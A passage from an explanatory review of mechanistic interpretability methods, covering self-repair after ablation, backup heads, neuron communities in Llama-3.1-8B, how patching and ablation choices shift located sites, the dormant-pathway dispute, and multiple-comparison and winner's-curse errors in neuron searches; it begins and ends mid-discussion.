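In this example, the remaining neurons keep doing what they did before. In a real model, an ablation changes the residual stream that later layers receive, so those layers' outputs can change too. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured these changes in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact.

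The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted word, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and let the later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, because replacing a layer's output should also disrupt later layers, making the total effect at least as large.

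McGrath and colleagues found two reasons why ablating an attention layer can understate its direct effect on the predicted word's logit. A later attention layer often added more to the logit after the ablation, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower it, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a middle layer that directly adds 1.0 to the logit would therefore lower it by only about 0.3.

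Ablating a component can have a total effect near zero for two reasons. A later component may cancel whatever the ablated one adds, so it contributes nothing to the final answer and the ablation result is correct. Or a backup may supply the same value only when the component is missing. In that case, the component does produce the answer in an ordinary run, but ablation fails to detect its contribution.

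In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads on ordinary text and looked for this kind of compensation, called self-repair. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families and sizes. It was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head made the correct token more likely.

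Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before making a prediction, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so dividing by the smaller size magnifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

A few MLP neurons also did a large share of the repair, but different neurons did so on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. A researcher who finds a backup neuron with one prompt therefore cannot assume that it does the same job on others.

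Layers also oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of the network. The cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers added averaged about −0.2, where 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

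Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution often shifted the next layer's output towards the missing vector, especially early in the network. An intervention on one layer therefore also changes what the next layer does. Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 show this pattern, but GPT-2, the main model in Meng and colleagues' tracing experiments, does not. The same one-layer intervention may therefore measure something different in GPT-2 and in Llama.

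### Finding the backups

The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must name Mary as the person John gives a drink to. Three attention heads copy "Mary" to the end of the prompt. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight other heads, which earlier research had identified as backups, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding these eight at their original outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57, so they compensate for part of the loss. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

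To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each head, first in the intact model and again after removing the three main heads, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary one-at-a-time ablation and 50% for guessing. When, as a control, they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did about as much damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads and not to damage in general.

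Researchers must already know the main heads to use the method. The evidence beyond this task is also weaker. In 12 further tests, Gong and colleagues compared how much a head's effect grew with its measured share of the repair. The correlation was positive in 11 of the tests but averaged only 0.12.

Calling these heads backups suggests that they switch on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components behind self-repair are already responding to the main signal in the intact model. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carry much of the verdict. They then varied the signal λ in these core neurons from its normal value (1) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite verdict (−1), and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions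 contributed:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the neuron's contribution that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ measures its response to their signal. For example, a hypothetical later neuron with own = 0 and γ = −0.5 opposes the verdict by 0.5 in the intact model, contributes nothing when the signal is neutral, and supports the original verdict by 0.5 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would think that the neuron had begun to compensate for the ablation, although its own and γ values were the same throughout.

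Of the 81 directions, 68 responded reliably to the core signal, and γ was negative for 52 of those. Lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. Gong and colleagues' results fit this gradual account better than a sudden switch, because the eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 before any ablation and contributed more as the researchers removed more of the main heads. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a small ablation effect partly reflects opposition in the intact model, not just a side effect of damaging it. However, most of their evidence comes from a single true-or-false task.

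### Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

If neurons act in groups, one can search for the groups directly. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B. The study, published in November by the interpretability company Goodfire, used ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. The search had three steps:

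1. At the last token of each prompt, score every MLP neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the top prediction's log-probability, ignoring the sign. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. Build a graph that links two neurons if they appear together on far more prompts than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Use a standard algorithm to divide the graph into closely linked groups, called communities. Repeat this at six levels of detail, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.

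The researchers then tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They measured how much each intervention changed the model's predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the original probability of each possible next word and q is its probability after the intervention, then:

KL divergence = the sum of p × ln(p ÷ q) over all words

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was originally certain of one word, a divergence of 0.05 means the word keeps 95% probability, 0.7 means it keeps 50%, and 5 means it keeps less than 1%.

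A community had to pass three tests in the same set of layers. The last column gives the median result for a community that helps the model continue after the word "an", which must precede a vowel sound.

| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence required | Result for "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |
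| Layer necessity | All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |

The third test is needed because any group of neurons would pass the second if the MLP blocks in these layers hardly affect a prediction. The 17 "always on" neurons each ranked among the five highest in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. Like the general-purpose neurons that Balogh found in GPT-2 Small, they can rank highly on a prompt about one fact without being specific to that fact.

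The "an" community has six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen without checking whether the community was active. Removing the community changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an", for example, from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only the community and four "always on" neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, largely preserved the predictions.

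Removing just the six changed the predictions more than removing nearly every MLP neuron in those layers (4.99 against 3.15). This suggests that some of the other neurons make words that do not fit after "an" more likely, and that the six normally outweigh them.

To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues removed the other MLP neurons in the six layers, except the "always on" ones, and then tested the model with each possible combination of the six left in. The table shows some of the average results.

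| Community neurons removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when it is the only one left, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Testing the neurons one at a time would miss all six, as in the Dublin example. These averages come from 100 prompts on which the community had already passed the tests, so the redundancy may be less complete on other prompts. They also do not measure the effect of removing one neuron from an otherwise intact model.

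In one community that copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so not every community is redundant. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a neuron plays a small role because removing it alone has little effect, or that an important role always belongs to a group.

Of the new prompts, 10.3% had a community that passed all three tests in at least one layer, 8.7% in at least four layers and 3.3% in at least twelve. To estimate how many would pass by chance, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer in a smaller run. The shuffled communities passed on about 3% of prompts, and the real ones on about 10%. A community that passes accounts only for what the MLP blocks in the tested layers contribute, and the tests leave the rest of the model in place.

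These communities provide little evidence about where facts are stored. A language model sorted the communities found at one level of detail into types. It labelled 42.3% as completing common phrases such as "each other" and only 3.7% as retrieval and computation, a category that includes arithmetic and copying as well as facts. Facts may be under-represented because the search covered only the last token of the prompt, while Meng and colleagues' early site and the entity cells are at the subject's name.

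The method also puts each neuron in only one community at each level of detail, so it can separate neurons that work together if one of them also belongs to another group. Shilov and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B. It remains unknown whether other models have an "an" community and, if they do, whether it is equally redundant.

### Information spread over several positions

A model can also hold the same information at several tokens. Causal tracing often recovers much of a fact from one token, but patching one token failed for in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in the prompt. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of one of eight tasks, such as capitalising a word, repeating it, doubling a number or giving an antonym.

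They saved the activation at the last token of the examples, averaged it over ten prompts for one task, and copied it into a prompt for another task. If that position determined the task, the model should have switched tasks. It never did at any of the 28 layers, probably because the other examples still showed the original task. Yet a simple classifier could identify the task from the same position almost perfectly. Replacing this activation with zeros in layer 14 did not lower accuracy.

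Cheng and Zhang then replaced the layer 8 activations at all the example tokens at once. When the replacements came from the capitalising task, the model capitalised words instead of repeating them in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only the activations at the examples' answers worked almost as well (94%), but replacing only those at the inputs, or only those at the last example, never worked.

Patching worked unusually well on that pair of tasks. Across all 56 ordered pairs, patching the answer tokens switched the task in 16.7% of cases on average, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Patching failed even to switch the task from capitalising a word to capitalising it and adding a full stop. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the patched activations carry a template for the form of the answer. If so, patching more positions revealed information that patching one position missed, but that information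 was narrower than the task.

They repeated the test with ten trials in each of three other models, and the best pair switched in 40–90% of trials. The best layer was always about 30% of the way through the network, which they interpret as a general stage of processing. But in the main model, layer 8 was the earliest of the four layers they list for this test, so an earlier layer might have worked as well.

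They also added noise to the first token of the final question, which lowered accuracy by 53–100% in layers up to 14. Copying an activation into this position never switched the task, so they describe the position as necessary but not sufficient. However, the token is part of the word the model has to work on, so the noise may have just hidden the question. In that case, the drop in accuracy would be weak evidence that the position holds the task.

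### Single neurons that control an output

Other experiments show that one neuron can be enough to control what a model does. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) pushed the residual stream along a single neuron's output vector at different strengths. One neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switched the output from English to Chinese on 12 of 12 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, a neuron in layer 19, one layer after Feucht and colleagues' addition neurons, made the model multiply two numbers when the prompt asked it to add them.

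A gradient-based search would probably have missed both neurons. The language neuron was in the bottom few percent by gradient score, and the arithmetic neuron came last in a pool of 61. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but these neurons have little effect until the change is fairly large. Shilov and colleagues' search also starts from gradients, so it may have the same weakness. Liu does not extend the criticism to integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons.

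The strength of the push determines the result. If g is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the residual stream, and the two start at right angles, the stream's alignment with the neuron's output becomes:

alignment = g ÷ √(1 + g²)

The arithmetic neuron began to turn addition into multiplication at an alignment of about 0.3, which requires adding a vector nearly a third as long as the whole stream. At about 0.75, the output began to break down. Depending on the strength chosen, a researcher who tried only one could conclude that the neuron does nothing, that it controls the operation, or that it just damages the model.

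The usable range also depends on the model family. In seven of eight models, output collapsed when the added vector was about 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the stream, but in Gemma-3-4B it collapsed at 0.31 times. In Gemma, a normalisation step after the MLP block also limits how far any one neuron can move the stream, so raising a neuron's activation may never move it far enough to change behaviour.

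Like the strongest entity-cell injections, these pushes go far beyond ordinary activity, during which the alignment stays close to 0 for most neurons, so they do not show how much the model normally relies on a neuron. Not every neuron produces the effect, though. When Liu used a different score to choose candidates from 200 neurons for the arithmetic switch, pushing the top-ranked ones individually had no effect.

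Ahmad and colleagues' main test of their core neurons avoids this problem, because it gave each neuron only a value that it takes on a real prompt. They switched the core neurons to their values for a matching statement with the opposite verdict. This removed 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict in each of the four models, with one neuron switched in Llama-3-8B and two each in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Removing a neuron's signal would probably reduce that preference by less, because neutralising a neuron is a smaller change than switching it to the opposite value.

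This is good evidence that very small sites can matter in several model families. However, every prompt used the same template. The Llama neuron also directly promotes words such as "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false", so it seems to help express a verdict, and the facts behind the verdict may be elsewhere. The neurons' relative depths vary from 0.58 in Llama to 0.89 for one of the two Qwen neurons, so finding the site in one family gives only a rough idea of where to look in another.

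## How the choice of intervention changes the located site

Two researchers can test the same fact in the same model and locate it in different places because they intervene or measure the result differently. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in which components they replaced, what they replaced them with and which tokens they made the replacements at.

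### Noise or a swapped subject

Causal tracing hides the subject with random noise. The main alternative is to swap in a similar subject, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They restored MLP activations at the last token of the subject, in windows of five neighbouring layers. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with a swapped subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

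The two methods remove different information, which may explain part of the gap. A swap keeps whatever the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum have in common, such as being famous landmarks, while noise removes that too. A layer that mainly helps the model recognise a landmark could therefore show a large effect with noise and none with a swap.

Noise can also stop the model from working normally. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. Normally, the heads that copy the answer put 58% of their attention on "Mary". When a swap made "John" the right answer, they attended to "John" instead, in the same way. With noise, they split their attention between the two names (26% and 21%). After a swap, restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention brought back all of the model's preference for the right name. After noise, it brought back only about half.

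Adding noise doesn't always localise the effect more sharply. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers concentrated the effect in a few MLP layers up to four times as strongly as noise did, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda also compare the methods on a task where GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year, and they describe the heads found by each as mostly different. That overstates the gap for one of their measures, the logit difference, because each method found five helpful heads and three of them were the same.

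They used noise of three standard deviations throughout, as Meng and colleagues did, so they did not test whether weaker noise would bring the two maps closer together. But weak noise makes effects reported as fractions unreliable. If noise lowers the answer's probability only from 0.50 to 0.48, a chance rise of 0.01 counts as recovering half of the lost probability.

### One layer or several

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP blocks at once because single blocks had little effect. To test how this choice affects the results, Zhang and Nanda restored one layer at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. With the original settings, noise and probability, restoring layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the summed effects for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring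 single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15.

They suggest that restoring several layers together may keep corrupted information from passing between them, or that the layers may jointly complete a step that none can complete alone. Either way, no single layer accounts for the full height of the peak.

### What replaces an ablated activation

An ablation replaces the original activation with another value. Suppose a neuron's activation lies between 4.9 and 5.1 on every prompt. Zeroing it removes about five times its output vector, which may do a lot of damage. Replacing it with its mean (5.0), or with its value on another prompt (resample ablation), changes almost nothing. Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on the neuron's output at all, while the other two test whether it depends on the part that varies between prompts. Yavuz's capital-city neurons behaved much like this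 one.

Miller and colleagues showed how the choice of ablation can change which circuit counts as correct. They studied a tiny transformer that runs a known program for reporting what share of the letters so far are x. One connection in it carries only each letter's position. Zeroing this connection removes that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Resample ablation instead substitutes a value from another prompt, which carries the same position, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation and then tested three automatic search methods that rely on resampling, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and redefined the correct circuit by resampling. All three methods then found it exactly.

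In trained models, the choice of intervention sometimes matters very little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school maths problems by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. For individual units, the effect of the choice depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from zero and mean ablation across tests of grammar. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five models, including Llama and Mistral, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The two ablations are nearly the same in the first five models because the average activations are almost exactly zero, whereas in GPT-2 the averages are often further from zero.

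The replacement matters much more in tests of sufficiency, which keep a few components and replace everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that three kinds of replacement agreed to within seven points when the researchers removed the located components. When they kept only those components, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases if everything else was set to zero, but in only 3% if it was replaced with resampled values. Zeros are not always less disruptive, though. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation so disruptive that more components had to stay in the circuit to preserve performance.

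Resampling can also add evidence for a wrong answer. In one test by Miller and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B had to name an athlete's sport from three options. When averages replaced activations throughout the model, it answered correctly about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When activations from an athlete in a different sport replaced them, it was correct 0% of the time. The proposed circuit also scored 0% when the activations outside it came from an athlete in a different sport. This shows that the rest of the model could still outweigh the circuit, which may still contain information about the original athlete.

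### Probability or logit difference

Researchers usually measure an effect by the probability of the right answer or by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. The logit difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In this invented example, the right answer is "Paris", the wrong one is "Rome", and a researcher restores two layers in turn:

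| Run | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of "Rome" | Logit difference | Gain in probability | Gain in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0.05 | 0.40 | −2.08 | – | – |
| Layer A restored | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.69 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| Layer B restored | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 2.77 |

Layer A matters three times as much as layer B when measured by probability, but only half as much when measured by logit difference. The two measures disagree because layer A makes "Paris" more likely without changing "Rome", while layer B mostly makes "Rome" less likely.

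Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference because it ignores components that raise both answers equally, such as one that makes all city names more likely. It also detects harmful components more reliably than probability does. In the John and Mary task, two heads are known to work against the right answer. After a swap, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. A head needed an effect of about −0.027 to stand out, and one of the two reached only −0.022. When the researchers replaced all the names with random ones, the average probability fell to 0.0005, and they could not detect either head from probability but still could from the logit difference.

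However, the logit difference does not account for other words. In the table, restoring layer B leaves 85% of the probability on words other than "Paris" and "Rome", so the model may not name a city at all. Reporting both measures would show this.

The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after computing percentages. Suppose a circuit has logit differences of 3 and 1 on two prompts where the full model has 4 and 0.1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, while averaging the per-prompt percentages (75% and 1,000%) gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found this problem in the best-known circuit for the John and Mary task, where a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

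The original study of that circuit reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference, but this figure depends partly on the intervention settings. Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they replaced individual connections instead of whole components, and lower ones when they used resampled values or replaced activations at every token. Some combinations of settings gave more than 100%, and others less than 0%, which would mean the circuit prefers the wrong name.

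### Which tokens to corrupt and restore

On the same task, the choice of which token to corrupt changes which heads are located. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they found most of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but at most one of the three that copy the answer. When they corrupted the first mentions of both names, they found all three copying heads with nearly every combination of method and measure, but the steering heads with none. Both maps are correct but partial, because changing the second "John" disturbs which name is repeated, while changing the earlier names disturbs the names that the model can copy.

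A central question about facts is whether the last token of the subject is special, as Meng and colleagues concluded. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP blocks at every token in GPT-2 XL and summed the effects across layers. The table gives the total at the last subject token divided by the total at the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
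| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token of the subject has the largest effect when the intervention is a swap and the effect is scored by probability, but the middle tokens have a larger total effect when the intervention is noise and the score is logit difference. So the claim that the model recalls a fact at the last subject token depends more on the measure than the usual plots suggest.

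### Activations the model never produces

Patching one part of an activation can create a combination of values that never occurs in normal operation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple proof for two neurons. Suppose that normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero, and that one prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first neuron's value from the first prompt and the second neuron's value from the second prompt gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each value is normal on its own. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the neurons' axes, so nearly any study that patches single neurons on enough prompts will produce such combinations.

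An intervention that produces activations unlike those from real inputs does no harm if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate an otherwise inactive unit, which may then produce the answer the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes made the network classify one example of class B as class A, but only through a unit that is never active for real examples of class A. They also showed that an intervention can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

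*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proved that the measured effect of patching a component also includes interactions with the state of other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. If a neuron seems important after a very large change, part of its measured effect may therefore be due to the size of the change.

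### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers often patch a trained direction instead of a neuron, as Feucht and colleagues did with addition. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is one method for finding such a direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

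- Unit 1 holds x, but the output ignores it.
- Unit 2 is always 0, but the output would add twice its value.
- Unit 3 holds x, and the output adds its value.

With an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5). We then patch from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines units 1 and 2 equally. The difference between the runs along this direction comes entirely from unit 1, but the patch spreads it over both units and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2×2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch produces this output by switching on unit 2, while unit 3, which normally carries the signal, doesn't change.

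Patching a direction inside an MLP block can give a misleading result. In GPT-2 small, each block turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP block to carry the order of the names in the John and Mary task. Patching it lowered the model's logit difference for the right name by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% once they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output. Patching the whole block, which should carry at least as much information, slightly increased the logit difference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same tests, so patching directions can also give a sound result.

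They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, and showed that a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as a patch along one direction. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts successfully in so many layers, since an edit can create a new pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test would also reject genuine directions. In the three-unit network, unit 3 is the genuine direction, but part of it also has no effect on the output. They calculate that patching only the remaining part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, they use the remaining part at its reduced length. Patching fully along that part's direction, as Makelov and colleagues describe, gives 5 again. Doing the same for the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, so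 the test cannot distinguish the two in this small network.

The objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch in GPT-2 small changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a signal, so one that shifts the logits by nearly half still matters. In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way may learn only to produce one answer, and they recommend training on many facts and testing on others.

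The two groups agree that this MLP block carries little information about the order of the names, but disagree about whether a patch that works there is an illusion or a discovery about the network. The failure of the whole-block patch is the most useful evidence of where the model normally stores a fact, because it does not depend on how one divides the direction.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers did not change. Switching the pathways off after a successful patch showed whether the patch had relied on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes came mainly through the planted pathways, except when each neuron involved stayed within its normal range. Measuring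 how far the patched activation was from normal ones did not expose these cases, and on the pronoun task two common distance measures did worse than guessing.

To test whether unmodified models contain such pathways, Liu and Chen limited later neurons to their normal ranges and checked whether the effect of each successful patch survived. At most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on abnormal values. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B. When they barred DAS from the directions most likely to hold the real signal, up to about 32% of DAS's successes on verb agreement in that model depended heavily on abnormal values.

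This is only partly reassuring for ordinary patching. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94% of the cases with abnormal individual values, but at most 2.6% of those where only the combination was abnormal. The proof by Grant and colleagues predicts the second kind of case when researchers patch single neurons. The check also covered only MLP neurons at the last token, and neither task with planted pathways involved recalling facts.

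### The choices that matter most for neurons and layers

For a claim about a single neuron, the replacement value usually matters most, because it determines whether the test detects a constant output or information about the fact. This is probably not a problem for the knowledge neurons Dai and colleagues identified. Those neurons' average activation on random sentences was close to zero, so zeroing them is much like mean ablation. A bigger weakness is that Dai and colleagues measured only the probability of the right answer. Patching a neuron with values from real prompts is less prone to the dormant-pathway problem than training a direction, because it doesn't involve searching for a direction that works.

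For a claim about a single layer, the corruption and the window matter most. In GPT-2 XL, the noise and wide window that Meng and colleagues used each sharpened the peak in the middle layers, and measuring probability gave more weight to the last subject token. When Zhang and Nanda restored one layer at a time, no combination of corruption and measure produced a strong peak in the middle layers, though they do not call the peak an illusion.

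Models should be compared under the same intervention settings, but even then the tests may not be equivalent. Zeroing a unit in Llama is nearly the same as replacing its activation with the average, while in GPT-2 it can be a much larger change. A difference between the two models under zero ablation could therefore come from their average activations, even if both models use the units being compared in the same way.

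## Selection effects and sampling error

Even when researchers fix the intervention settings in advance, the site they find is an estimate. They test a limited number of prompts and may choose the winner from hundreds of thousands of neurons, so chance affects both which neuron comes first and how large its effect looks. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* treats the search for circuits as a statistical problem, and the same approach works for single neurons and layers. If s(c, x) is the effect of intervening on component c for prompt x, the quantity to estimate is:

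μ(c) = the average of s(c, x) over every prompt that the claim covers

A study measures only the average effect over its own n prompts. If the effect has a standard deviation of σ across prompts, that average typically differs from μ(c) by about its standard error, σ ÷ √n. With a σ of 0.2 and 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.02.

### The largest of half a million scores

Suppose that no MLP neuron in Qwen2.5-7B had any effect on some behaviour. *Reviser* (2026) lists the model as having 28 layers with 18,944 MLP neurons each, or 530,432 in all. Dividing each neuron's average effect by its standard error gives a score that would lie between −2 and 2 for about 95% of the neurons. The largest score would be much higher. If p is the chance that one score exceeds some value, the chance that at least one of N independent scores exceeds it is:

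1 − (1 − p)^N

For a score of 4.7, p is about 1.3 in a million, and the formula gives a 50% chance that at least one of 530,432 neurons scores that high by luck. A score of 4.7 would be very strong evidence for a neuron chosen in advance, but it is about what the top neuron would reach by luck. The table shows how the problem grows with the number of candidates in this model.

| Candidates | Number | Typical largest score by chance | Score that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
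|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Attention heads | 784 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| MLP neurons in one layer | 18,944 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| All MLP neurons | 530,432 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

Picking the best layer is therefore much less prone to this error than picking the best neuron. Chance can also hide a real effect, because about 700 of the neurons would score above 3 by luck, and a neuron whose real effect is worth a score of 3 would be hard to distinguish from them. These figures assume independent, normally distributed scores. The typical maximum is lower when neurons fire together, and it can be much higher when scores are based on very few prompts, as they may have been in the entity-cell search.

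The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of candidates. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends it for studies that scan many components and report the best one. The correction costs less data than one might expect. For an effect on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard bound guarantees an error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, if:

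n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Measuring one neuron's effect to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 prompts. The same guarantee for all 530,432 neurons at once takes about 3,400 prompts, because the allowed failure probability, δ, must be divided by the number of neurons. The obstacle is computation, because testing each neuron separately on that many prompts would take about 1.8 billion runs of the model.

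*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, the analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper reproduces the error in a BERT model with random weights, where many internal signals appear to correlate with whether a film review is positive.

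A correction removes those correlations, but some false findings need a different control. One can run the whole search again on B networks with random weights and compute:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) ÷ (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared BERT-base with 100 networks that had random weights, using simple classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from each layer. Every layer of BERT-base did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. A researcher who compared the layers only with guessing would have located both kinds of information throughout the model, although much of it was already available from the words themselves. Outperforming random networks is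 a weak test of claims about facts, such as the capitals of countries, because a network with random weights has not learned any facts.

### Effects measured on the prompts used for the search

Selecting the neuron with the largest measured effect also tends to overestimate that effect. Suppose 100 neurons each have a real effect of 0.10, and a study measures each with a standard error of 0.05. The highest measurement will be about 0.23 on average, because it is the one with the largest positive error. If the study measures the same neuron on new prompts, the result will average 0.10.

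When real effects differ, the winner is partly better and partly luckier. If the real effects and the errors are both normally distributed around zero, with variances τ² and σ², then:

expected real effect = measured effect × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

With equal variances, half of the measured effect disappears on new prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found shrinkage of about the predicted size in a related setting. A model wrote four versions of an instruction, far fewer candidates than a neuron search has, and the researchers kept the one that did best on a small test set.

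Measuring the effect on held-out prompts, which were not used in the search, removes this inflation, provided that those prompts are not then used to choose among several finalists. Sorting candidates by score favours lucky ones even when the test questions are new to all of them, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out about language model leaderboards.

Other controls deal with different errors:

| Control | What it helps rule out | What it leaves open |
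|---|---|---|
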